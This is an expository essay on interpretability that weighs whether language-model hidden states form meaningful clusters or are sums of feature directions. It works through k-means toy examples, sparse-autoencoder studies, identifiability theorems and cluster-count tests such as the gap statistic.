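The argument for regions starts from next-word prediction, so the most direct test is on the model's output. Moving a hidden state towards a region's centroid should make the words that usually follow contexts in that region more likely, and more reliably than an equally large move in an unrelated direction. If sparse autoencoders describe the space better than clusters do, adding a latent's direction should change the output more precisely than moving towards a centroid.

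## The case that clusters are by-products of the method

Clusters could be by-products of the method if each hidden state is a sum of many separate features. Hidden states that share several features would then be close together, and a clustering algorithm would group them. Each group would be only a common combination of features. The model would have the features, but the group would exist because the algorithm must assign every hidden state to a single cluster.

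### Hidden states as sums of features

Many interpretability researchers assume that a model represents each feature, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, as a direction in the space of hidden states. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the hidden state as

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\,w_i$$

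Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature i, and $f_i$ is its strength in the current text. Most of these strengths are zero. A suitable decoder can recover them even in superposition, where feature directions overlap.

The overlap causes interference, where a reading along one feature's direction also picks up other active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. If only green is active, with strength 1, the reading along the red direction is −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero removes the error. If green and blue are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

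*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates superposition in small networks but cautions that it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. The idea that an activation is a sum of feature directions is therefore a hypothesis for a model like Llama-3.1-8B.

It does fit the last-layer equation behind the argument from prediction. Substituting the sum for h in that equation gives

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(w)}=\sum_i f_i\,(a_v-a_w)\cdot w_i$$

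so each feature adds its own amount to the preference for one word over another. Contexts with the same active features will have similar predictions and nearby hidden states, even if the model has no categories beyond the features themselves.

### Two yes/no features

To see what clustering does to such sums, suppose French is a vector of length 3 and legal language is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Each feature is present in half of the texts, independently of the other. The hidden states are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), all equally common.

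A feature of length ℓ that is present with probability p adds $\ell^2p(1-p)$ to the variance, so French adds 2.25 and legal adds 0.25, for a total of 2.5. The variance explained is the share of this total that remains when we replace each point with its cluster's centroid.

| K | Best k-means clusters | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | French, not French | 90% |
| 3 | One side whole, the other split into legal and not legal | 95% |
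| 4 | The four combinations | 100% |

With K = 2, the legal feature disappears, although a linear probe could detect it perfectly. The 90% figure does not reflect that half of the features are missing.

With K = 3, k-means has two equally good solutions. One keeps the French texts together and splits the others, and the second splits the French texts and keeps the others together. The starting centroids determine which one k-means returns. Someone who saw only the second might conclude that the model distinguishes legal language in French but not in other languages.

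With K = 4, each combination of the two features gets its own cluster, so no single cluster represents either feature. To recover "legal", a researcher has to recognize that two of the clusters belong together, even though each is closer to a non-legal cluster than to the other legal one. A sparse autoencoder with two latents, one for each direction, reconstructs all four points exactly.

Frequency matters as well as length. A feature of length 3 that is present in 1% of texts adds only 0.09 to the variance, about a third as much as the legal feature. K-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size, which further disadvantages rare features.

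The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty independent yes/no features make 1,048,576 combinations but need only 20 directions. If all the directions have the same length and each feature is present half the time, k-means with K = 2 has twenty equally good solutions, each of which explains 5% of the variance. The largest mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted had 32,000 centroids, fewer than the 32,768 combinations of just 15 such features. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) makes the general argument that clustering needs about N parameters to distinguish N regions, while a sparse code with N parameters can distinguish up to $2^k$, where k is the number of non-zero entries.

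*MAD-Bayes* (2012) compares k-means, which puts each picture in one cluster, with a variant that allows a picture to have several features. The data are one neutral and one smiling photograph of each of 200 people. With two groups, both methods make the same kind of split. With three clusters and three features, the methods have the same number of parameters and produce similar-looking average faces, but they sort the pictures quite differently. A recognisable centroid therefore doesn't guarantee that the cluster's members are the pictures, or texts, that have the feature.

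### When combinations are the right description

The example assumes that the model represents French and legal separately. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes an alternative code in which every combination of colour and shape has its own unit. A linear probe could still detect red, although the code arguably has no feature for it. If a language model worked this way, clusters that correspond to combinations would describe it correctly and the probe would be misleading.

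Cluster centroids could help tell these cases apart. If features add, the vector from the non-legal centroid to the legal one is the same in French as in other languages, here (0, 1). If each combination of features has its own orthogonal direction, the two vectors are at right angles to each other.

Olah also points out that superposition and free combination compete for the same space. A set of m yes/no units can store only m features that combine in every possible way, but it can store many more if few of them are active at once. A model with far more features than dimensions therefore can't use all the combinations, so the count for twenty features exaggerates the problem. Even so, 1,000 features with exactly three active at a time give about 166 million combinations, more than the 100 million hidden states that Shafran and colleagues used to fit each mixture.

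If features exclude one another, a cluster can match a single feature. A text about a tulip is usually not also about a dog, so each topic can have its own cluster. Bengio and colleagues list "natural clustering" among reasonable assumptions about data and suggest that categories such as kinds of object tend to occupy separate regions with few examples in between. The case against clusters is strongest for properties that combine freely, such as language, tone and subject.

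That case is also hard to reconcile with Zhao and Thrampoulidis's finding that factors had a clear meaning only in combination. If the directions have no clear meaning separately, it is hard to argue that they are the model's real concepts and the combinations are by-products.

### Finer partitions of coloured words

Rumbelow's test on a real model used prompts such as "40 (blue) red" and is close to the two-feature example. The final colour is the more prominent feature, and the bracketed colour is the weaker one. Rumbelow compared the regions at each setting with two sets of labels, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

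| Regions | Agreement with final colour | Agreement with ordered colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The coarsest partition follows the prominent feature exactly, and finer ones come closer to the combinations of features. The two scores for five regions match those of a partition that would split two of the final colours by bracketed colour and leave the third whole. This is the same lopsided result as K = 3 in the two-feature example. With 29 regions, the partition divides prompts that have the same two colours. Those prompts differ only in the number at the start, so the extra regions must reflect the number.

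In a variant with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse partition had one region for red and one for blue, and the finer partition split each by bracketed colour, so yellow still had no region of its own. Rumbelow expects the same pattern in general. For example, if colour words also differ in language and grammatical role, finer settings will divide each colour by language and then by role, multiplying the number of regions each time without producing a single region for French across colours.

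The distances still contained information about the weaker feature. With three regions, the nearest one always matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the bracketed colour. Assigning each hidden state to a single region discards this information. The experiment covers one layer, one processing order and prompts in which almost nothing else varies, so it shows that partitions can behave this way, but not how often they do on ordinary text.

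### Concepts without edges

Some concepts are hard to cluster even on their own because they vary by degrees. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of sentences that differed mainly in one graded property, such as temperature, age, year or colour. The hidden states at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B formed smooth curves and surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds, and nearby points had similar meanings. Days of the week formed a cycle, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it.

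Suppose that the hidden states for hue lie evenly around a circle. K-means will cut the circle into K equal arcs, and the variance explained is

$$\left(\frac{\sin(\pi/K)}{\pi/K}\right)^2$$

The fit is 41% for two clusters, 68% for three, 93% for seven and 98% for twelve. It improves gradually, and no value of K stands out. Rotating all the boundaries by the same angle doesn't change the fit, so the starting centroids and chance variation in the sample determine where "red" ends and "orange" begins. Each cluster would look sensible, since neighbouring hues are similar.

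Bhalla and colleagues also moved hidden states step by step between centroids, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the model's later layers respond to position on the curve and not just to a category.

But it doesn't show that ordinary text fills the whole curve. There are only seven days, and the hidden states for each day's name could form a tight clump, with little between the clumps. Clustering by day would then be reasonable even though the days lie on a circle. The argument from continuity is more convincing for temperature, age and hue, which have no fixed list of values.

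Curves also complicate the view that a hidden state is a sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues propose a broader model in which each term of the sum is a point on a manifold, and a single direction is the simplest case. They don't claim that real networks fit it exactly. In this model, a cluster would still be a combination, but of positions on several curves.

### Sparse autoencoders have the same problem

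On curved concepts, what sparse autoencoders do is closer to clustering than to recovering the features that clustering mixes together. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They found many partly redundant latents that each covered a stretch of the curve, whereas ideally a small, fixed group of latents would span each curve and their strengths would give the position on it. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

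A curve can have many equally good sets of such stretches. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this could explain why sparse autoencoders learn different latents in different runs. A latent for "the 1990s" may therefore be as much a by-product of the method as a cluster with the same label.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to the encoder. In the older design, which sets negative scores to zero, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that keeps only scores above a learned threshold. TopK autoencoders work best when concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions.

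To test this, Hindupur and colleagues made artificial clusters in two dimensions, at different distances from the origin. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of a cluster's members it detects with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The older design and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that a line could not. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

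A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions of internal variation. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an autoencoder called SpaDE, which compares each point with learned prototypes:

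$$z=\mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,d(x)\big),\qquad d_i(x)=\lVert x-W_i\rVert^2$$

Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative weights that add up to 1, usually with many exact zeros. These weights resemble the responsibilities in a Gaussian mixture with round components of equal size. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both of the two-dimensional clusters, though it sometimes split one cluster into several.

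This result gives clustering some support, because a method based on distance found groups that the usual autoencoders missed. But the artificial data consisted of clusters, and Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another. Those are the conditions in which a cluster can match a feature. The tests don't show how SpaDE would handle concepts that can occur together, such as French and legal language in the same text.

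Like the older autoencoders, k-means is also limited to selecting convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, note that people name a latent from the texts that activate it, so in practice they interpret a set of examples and not a bare direction. In the older design, the region where several latents are active together is convex. A k-means cluster is convex because the boundary between two centroids is flat. If grey is at the centre of the hue circle, neither method can select every other colour and leave out grey. A researcher would have to join several clusters to do that.

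### The most prominent feature wins

Clustering may also find a real feature that isn't the one the researcher wants. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, when researchers hoped to find what a model knows without using labels. They examined contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. They also tested k-means with two clusters and a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance.

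They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, each film review in two versions, one labelled positive and one labelled negative. They normalized the hidden states for each label separately to remove most of the label's own effect. With ordinary prompts, all three unsupervised methods separated positive from negative reviews well.

Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying the review's sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. K-means and PCA separated the prompts by the added word instead, as did contrast-consistent search for many of its 50 random seeds.

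A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, the methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the label. Plots of the hidden states still showed the sentiment, as a smaller division within the two main groups. As in the two-feature example, the experiments used K = 2. Four clusters might have recovered the combinations of opinion and sentiment.

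K-means did better when the distraction was less direct. In another test, the prompt said that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search then predicted her wrong answers, while k-means still mostly found the correct topic. But small changes in wording could affect results even without a planted feature. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, k-means was more accurate when the prompt asked the model to interpret each question literally.

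These results show that a cluster's prominence is a poor guide to its importance, and that nothing in a method without labels specifies which feature the researcher had in mind. They don't show that the clusters were artifacts, because the prompts did contain "Banana" or "Shed" and the hidden states reflected this.

Prominence could also explain the best evidence for regions. Dalvi, Durrani and their colleagues, and later Rumbelow, found that clusters changed when further training changed the model. If training lengthens a feature's direction, that feature will contribute more to the distances and can determine the clusters. In the two-feature example, lengthening the legal direction from 1 to 4 and changing nothing else makes legal against non-legal the best split with K = 2, explaining 64% of the variance. The experiments show that clusters depend on the model, but their results are consistent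 with both a model that stores sums of features and one that forms regions.

### What local directions can recover

Most of these objections apply only to centroids, and supporters of regions can reply that a centroid is only part of a region's description. In the mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted, a region also has local directions, which can represent a feature that the centroid misses. With K = 2 in the example, the centroids are (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5). Giving each region the local direction (0, 1) recovers the legal feature, because legal texts have a coordinate of 0.5 along it and the others have −0.5. Similarly, a chain of regions can describe a curve, with each region's local direction following its part of the curve.

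Shafran and colleagues found evidence that this matters in Gemma-2-2B. They tested whether changing selected parts of the description changed a particular variable in the model's processing. Centroids alone did about as well as the full description for a place's continent, country or language. The score for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions. This fits the two-feature example, since an option's position can combine with almost any subject.

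The reply works partly by adopting the other side's idea, because a local direction is a feature that adds to the centroid. A mixture with a single region and enough local directions would be a sum of directions everywhere. The two views differ on whether a direction keeps its meaning from one region to another. If the local directions for legal language in French and non-French regions are parallel, one global direction describes the feature more simply, and the regions only divide it up. If the directions differ, or exist only in some regions, a single global dictionary would miss something the regions capture. The data determine only the subspace that a region's local directions span, not the individual directions, so a fair test would compare whole subspaces across regions.

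## The case that several groupings can be equally valid

K-means with K = 2 had two equally good ways to split the seven recipe and contract tokens. One grouped the French contract with the French recipes, and the other grouped it with the English contracts. A third position is that a grouping can only be right for a purpose, so it may be a mistake to ask which of these is real. On this view, the first grouping suits someone studying language, and the second suits someone studying subject matter.

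### Choosing a grouping for a purpose

This position comes from statistics. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argue in *Clustering: Science or Art?* that nobody can judge a clustering algorithm without knowing what the user wants the clusters for. They think a catalogue of clustering problems would be more useful than a search for the best general algorithm.

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) lists thirteen properties that people may want from clusters, some of which conflict. For example, a dense, connected region can contain points that are very far apart. Someone who wants each cluster's members to be similar has good reason to cut a wide ring of points with a ball of points inside it, because the largest distances in the data are between points on opposite sides of the ring. Textbooks often use this dataset to illustrate that k-means fails, because it cuts the ring into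 pieces. If the goal is to represent every point by a nearby centroid, with closeness measured by squared distance, the k-means optimum is the true clustering by definition.

Tools for working with hidden states also suit some purposes better than others. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines at steering a model towards a concept chosen in advance, but are well suited to finding which concepts predict clicks on a headline.

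Hennig doesn't conclude that every grouping is valid. Some people only want a convenient division of the data, such as market segments, while others, usually including interpretability researchers, want to discover structure that exists regardless of their choices. Even for discovering such structure, Hennig argues, the data alone can't determine the right grouping, because a real category may not form a cluster. For instance, men and women may give much the same answers to an attitude survey. The researcher has to say what kind of structure matters and how it would show up in the data.

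This makes the third position more convincing for descriptions of hidden states than for claims about how a model works. A model could use both language and subject matter, so a grouping by language and a grouping by subject could both be right. But whether later layers use a grouping doesn't depend on the purpose it was chosen for.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

There is also a mathematical argument that every clustering method involves a choice. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distances between points and put every point in exactly one group. He proved that no such method can meet three conditions at once:

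- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible grouping of the points, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if distances within groups shrink or stay equal and distances between groups grow or stay equal.

Three tokens are enough to show the conflict. Richness means that some distances, say 2, 3 and 4, make the method put each token in its own group. Since no two tokens share a group, consistency requires the answer to stay the same if any of these distances grow. Now suppose two tokens are close together and the third is far away, with distances 1, 10 and 10. Multiplying by 4 gives 4, 40 and 40. None of these is smaller than the distance it replaces, so the method must still return three groups. Scale invariance means it must also return three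 groups for 1, 10 and 10. The same argument works for any set of distances with a large enough multiplier, so the method can never put two tokens together, which contradicts richness.

Every method must therefore give up at least one condition. K-means with a fixed K gives up richness, because it always returns K groups. DP-means with a fixed threshold gives up scale invariance. On the seven tokens with λ = 5, its objective is lowest with two clusters, but doubling all coordinates changes that number to five.

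The theorem doesn't show that clusters are arbitrary. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the consistency condition is stronger than it sounds. Suppose six tight groups lie on a line at positions 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and then move to 0, 10, 100, 110, 200 and 210. No distance between groups has shrunk, so consistency requires the method to keep returning six groups, although merging them into three pairs may now describe the data better. Ackerman and Ben-David apply similar conditions to a score for groupings rather than to a method. The score of the six groups must not fall, but the score of the three pairs can rise above it. They prove that the three conditions are compatible when applied to a score.

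The theorem also covers all conceivable distances, so we can conclude little from it about any particular data set. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, could still have one obvious grouping. The theorem applies only to methods that put each point in one group, which excludes sparse autoencoders.

### Latents that split and merge

Experiments suggest that sparse autoencoders can give several valid descriptions of the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared runs with different random seeds and concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of hidden states, not a full list of the features the model uses.

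In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units have no smaller parts). Most of their tests used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding latents like these to the smallest autoencoder tended to reduce its error, so it was incomplete. Other latents were more specific versions of latents the smallest autoencoder already had. In earlier work, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had split into three, including one for letters and one for digits.

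Latents also merged. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates one. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, but the penalty on total activation strength is lower for the larger dictionary. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, their total strength is 2, while a single direction halfway between them needs a strength of only about 1.41.

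Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a large one. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. For instance, a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain information that its parts don't capture.

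Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, although they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results support a fairly mild version of the third position. The dictionaries with six and nine latents don't contradict each other, since anyone who knows which coloured shape is present also knows the colour and the shape. Two dictionaries that fitted equally well would be a bigger problem if neither could be translated into the other.

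### When only one answer fits

The main reply to the third position is that some problems have only one solution. A method is identifiable if, given enough data, only one answer fits, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the clusters or rescaling a direction. If hidden states met the assumptions of an identifiability theorem, a researcher who got a different answer would have made a mistake.

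Gaussian mixtures are identifiable, meaning that two mixtures with exactly the same density have the same components and weights. In one dimension, this is because the widest component dominates far from the centre, so the tail of the density determines it. Subtracting it leaves a remainder whose tail determines the next component, and so on.

Hennig points out that the true components of a mixture model are well defined only if the data come from exactly that kind of mixture. If the real density is slightly different, a mixture with more components, possibly very different ones, can fit it better. Hidden states probably don't follow such a mixture exactly, especially where they lie along a smooth curve like the one for hue. Components also need not form separate clumps. In one dimension, two equally common, equally wide components form a single peak if their centres are within two standard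 deviations of each other.

### Sparse dictionaries

For sparse dictionaries, the classical condition for a unique code depends on the spark, the smallest number of dictionary directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard result that if the spark is greater than 2m, no hidden state has two different codes with at most m active latents. Suppose two such codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same hidden state under the dictionary $D$, so that $Dz=Dz'$. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most 2m non-zero entries. If $z$ and $z'$ were different, some set of at most 2m directions would be linearly dependent, which contradicts a spark greater than 2m.

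A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" fails this test if the third direction is a linear combination of the first two. Its spark is then at most 3, and a blue square can be encoded either with the "blue" and "square" latents together or with the "blue square" latent alone. The splitting and merging that Leask and colleagues found is therefore close to the case the theorem rules out.

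The spark condition also assumes the dictionary is known. To recover the dictionary, researchers need assumptions about the data. The theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows an unknown number of features, but it limits how many can be present in each data point and identifies only the smallest set that accounts for the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a result by Cui and colleagues that requires extreme sparsity and feature directions at least 90 degrees apart.

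Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask for less. They want two training runs to give nearly the same dictionary and codes, whether or not these are the true concepts. Their theorem guarantees this if reconstruction error is low, latents appear in varied combinations, and the dictionary roughly preserves length:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

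This must hold for every code z that uses only latents active in some pair of observed hidden states. The two runs become identical except for order and sign as the error goes to zero.

Nelson and colleagues tested their most elaborate autoencoder on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The sets of active latents in two runs had an overlap of 0.997 out of 1. On hidden states from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the overlap was only 0.375. Reconstruction error was also far from zero, at 0.148 for vectors of length 1. They blame the training process, since this autoencoder had the lowest error of those they tried. But the result would also make sense if the hidden states weren't sparse sums of a fixed set of directions.

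### Two methods for extracting concepts

Some researchers try to get a unique answer by changing the data. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train on the differences between the hidden states of two texts. "Pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", for example, differ in three concepts but share a shape and an object. If hidden states are linear in the concepts, everything the texts share cancels out:

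$$\tilde x-x=A_V\,\delta_V$$

Here V is the set of concepts that can change within a pair, $\delta_V$ contains the changes, and the columns of $A_V$ are the concepts' directions. Joshi and colleagues assume these directions are linearly independent, so V can't have more concepts than the hidden state has dimensions. For any two concepts, there must also be pairs in which one may change while the other stays fixed.

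They prove that perfect reconstruction then recovers the changes up to an invertible linear mixing, and that requiring the codes to be sparse removes this mixing. For example, if each pair changes either language or tone, the correct code has one non-zero entry, while a code that uses the sum and the difference of the two changes would always have two.

In a test with two correlated concepts, the new method's learned codes had a correlation of 0.90 with the true labels, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.58 for a large public sparse autoencoder. On prompts about whether a model should refuse a request, the new method reached 0.62, about the same as the public autoencoder's 0.61, while the probe reached 0.90. The method's assumptions are more plausible for carefully matched texts than for random pairs of sentences, which may differ in a very large number of concepts. Some concepts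 may also almost always change together.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from next-word prediction instead. They treat concepts as hidden variables $c_1,\dots,c_\ell$ behind each text t, and prove that the final hidden state is approximately

$$h(t)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c_1\mid t);\dots;\log p(c_\ell\mid t)\big]+b$$

so it is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts. The theorem has three conditions. The first, that the output vectors of different words vary enough to span the space, is likely to hold in large models. The second is that the text almost completely determines the concepts, which is doubtful for an ambiguous opening such as "She picked up the bat".

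The third condition is harder to accept. Roughly, it requires the probabilities of all combinations of concepts to be nearly the same whichever word comes next. Liu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because each word involves only a few concepts, but one concept is enough to violate it. If "dog" makes an animal topic 90% likely and "tulip" makes it 10% likely, the two distributions differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

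Even if all three conditions hold, the theorem doesn't make the concepts identifiable. Liu and colleagues say that many decompositions can produce the same hidden states, so they add a sparsity requirement. They acknowledge that the conditions under which sparsity gives a unique decomposition often fail because data is limited and training is difficult.

### Unique answers to different questions

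Even a perfect identifiability theorem would not fully refute the third position, because it would prove an answer unique only within a chosen type of model. In the example with French and legal language as two yes/no features, suppose each of the four points is the centre of a small round cloud. A Gaussian mixture then identifies four components. The sparsest dictionary for the four centres, if it has two latents and allows no offset or negative strengths, has one direction for each feature. Each answer is unique for its type of model, even though the mixture has four units and the dictionary has two.

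Choosing between groupings takes other evidence, such as which one's units better predict the effect of an intervention. If one grouping did best on every such test, there would be little reason to think that validity depends on purpose. Joshi and colleagues found a small example in which the better setup depended on the test. When they gave their autoencoder more latents than there were varying concepts, its codes matched the true concepts much less well, but its directions became more accurate for steering.

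## What fit and the number of clusters show

Researchers often judge a clustering by its variance explained, which takes little compute and needs no labels. But this figure can be very high even for data with no clusters, and its best possible value never falls as the number of clusters grows.

### High fit without clusters

Take points that lie evenly along a line of length L. Their variance is $L^2/12$. The best k-means solution cuts the line into K equal segments, each with variance $(L/K)^2/12$, so

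$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{(L/K)^2/12}{L^2/12}=1-\frac{1}{K^2}$$

If points are spread evenly along a line, splitting them into K equal clusters explains 75% of the variance for K = 2, 94% for K = 4 and 99% for K = 10, even though the line has no gaps.

Adding clusters improves the fit more slowly when there are more dimensions. Cutting every side of a d-dimensional cube into m equal parts gives $K=m^d$ small cubes and leaves $1/m^2=K^{-2/d}$ of the variance as error. In ten dimensions, explaining 94% of the variance this way takes about a million clusters.

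In an informal comparison on Pythia-70M, whose hidden states have 512 dimensions, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance. The better sparse autoencoders of the same sizes explained more than 90%. An earlier version of the comparison reported up to 90% for k-means, but it defined variance explained differently. On GPT-2, another researcher found that 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance, while a sparse autoencoder with 32 active latents per token explained about 95%.

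To interpret scores of 72% to 87%, we need to know what data without clusters would score. The person who ran the Pythia comparison tried random data and got 70% to 85%, but hadn't checked the code and told readers not to trust the result. A score that high is impossible for one simple kind of random data.

Suppose the data form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with variance σ² in each. Clustering replaces each point x with a cluster number c, and a choice among K options carries at most log K of information. That information equals the drop in entropy (uncertainty about x) when we learn the cluster, so

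$$\log K\ \ge\ h(x)-h(x\mid c)$$

For the round cloud, $h(x)=\tfrac d2\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. If clustering leaves a mean squared error of D per dimension, then $h(x\mid c)\le\tfrac d2\log(2\pi eD)$, because no distribution with a given squared error has more entropy than a Gaussian. Combining these gives

$$\log K\ge\frac d2\log\frac{\sigma^2}{D},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{variance explained}=1-\frac{D}{\sigma^2}\le 1-K^{-2/d}$$

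With K = 16,384 and d = 512, the limit is about 3.7%.

This limit applies only to points not used for fitting. K-means scores higher on the points it was fitted to, because each centroid is the average of its own members. With 100,000 points and 16,384 clusters, even a random grouping explains about 16% of the variance. That is still far below 70%, so the random-data result was either a mistake or came from data that weren't a round cloud.

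Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. If a Gaussian cloud had nearly all its variance spread equally across 10 of the 512 directions, 16,384 clusters could explain at most about 86% of the variance. A single stretched Gaussian cloud could therefore score in the same range as the Pythia hidden states without containing any clusters.

Round noise is therefore too weak a baseline. Rumbelow found that 203 regions explained 50% to 53% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B when the reconstruction could also adjust the strength of each region's direction. On a round cloud with the same 2,304 dimensions, 203 random directions would explain less than 1%. The difference shows that the hidden states are stretched, but a stretched cloud need not have clumps. Null data should have the same mean and covariance as the real hidden states and differ only in having no clumps.

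### Tests against null data

Statisticians have built tests on this idea. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic, which compares the spread within clusters to the spread expected in reference data without clusters. *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) gives the formula as

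$$\mathrm{Gap}(K)=E^*[\log W_K]-\log W_K$$

Here $W_K$ is the spread within clusters, which equals the k-means objective J if we use squared distances. $E^*[\log W_K]$ is the average of $\log W_K$ over many artificial data sets, each clustered in the same way. The rule picks the smallest K for which $\mathrm{Gap}(K)\ge\mathrm{Gap}(K+1)-s_{K+1}$, where $s_{K+1}$ allows for chance variation in the artificial data.

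If the points and the reference data are both spread evenly along a line, the gap is about zero for every K, so the rule picks K = 1. In a second example, half the points are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1.

| K | Variance explained, even line | Variance explained, two clumps | Gap, two clumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | −0.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 99.6% | 3.22 |
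| 3 | 89% | 99.7% | 2.88 |
| 4 | 94% | 99.9% | 3.22 |

The rule correctly picks K = 2. Variance explained keeps rising after that, and the gap returns to its K = 2 value at K = 4, so choosing the largest gap would give a tie. *Semiparametric Elliptical Mixture Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) warns that in high dimensions the gap may keep growing as small artificial clusters are added, and also recommends the rule that stops early.

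The result depends on the reference data. *Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012) describes two common choices. One draws each coordinate evenly over its observed range, and the other fills a box aligned with the data's directions of greatest variance. If the real points lie evenly along the diagonal of a square, the first choice fills the whole square. Two clusters then explain 75% of the variance in the real data but only 37.5% in the reference data, so the gap rises from 0 at K = 1 to 0.92 at K = 2, and the rule rejects K = 1. With the second choice, the false clusters disappear because the box has the same shape as the data.

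The gap statistic can give the wrong number of clusters even when its uniform reference data are drawn from a suitable box. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites reports that the statistic tends to overestimate the number of clusters and may fail when clusters differ in density. Some researchers therefore recommend Gaussian instead of uniform reference data.

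SigClust is a significance test for clusters whose null hypothesis is that all the data come from one Gaussian, which may be stretched (*Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, 2013). The test splits the real data in two and computes the share of variance that the split leaves unexplained. It then fits a single Gaussian to the data, simulates many data sets from it and splits each in the same way. The p-value is the proportion of simulated data sets with a lower unexplained share than the real data.

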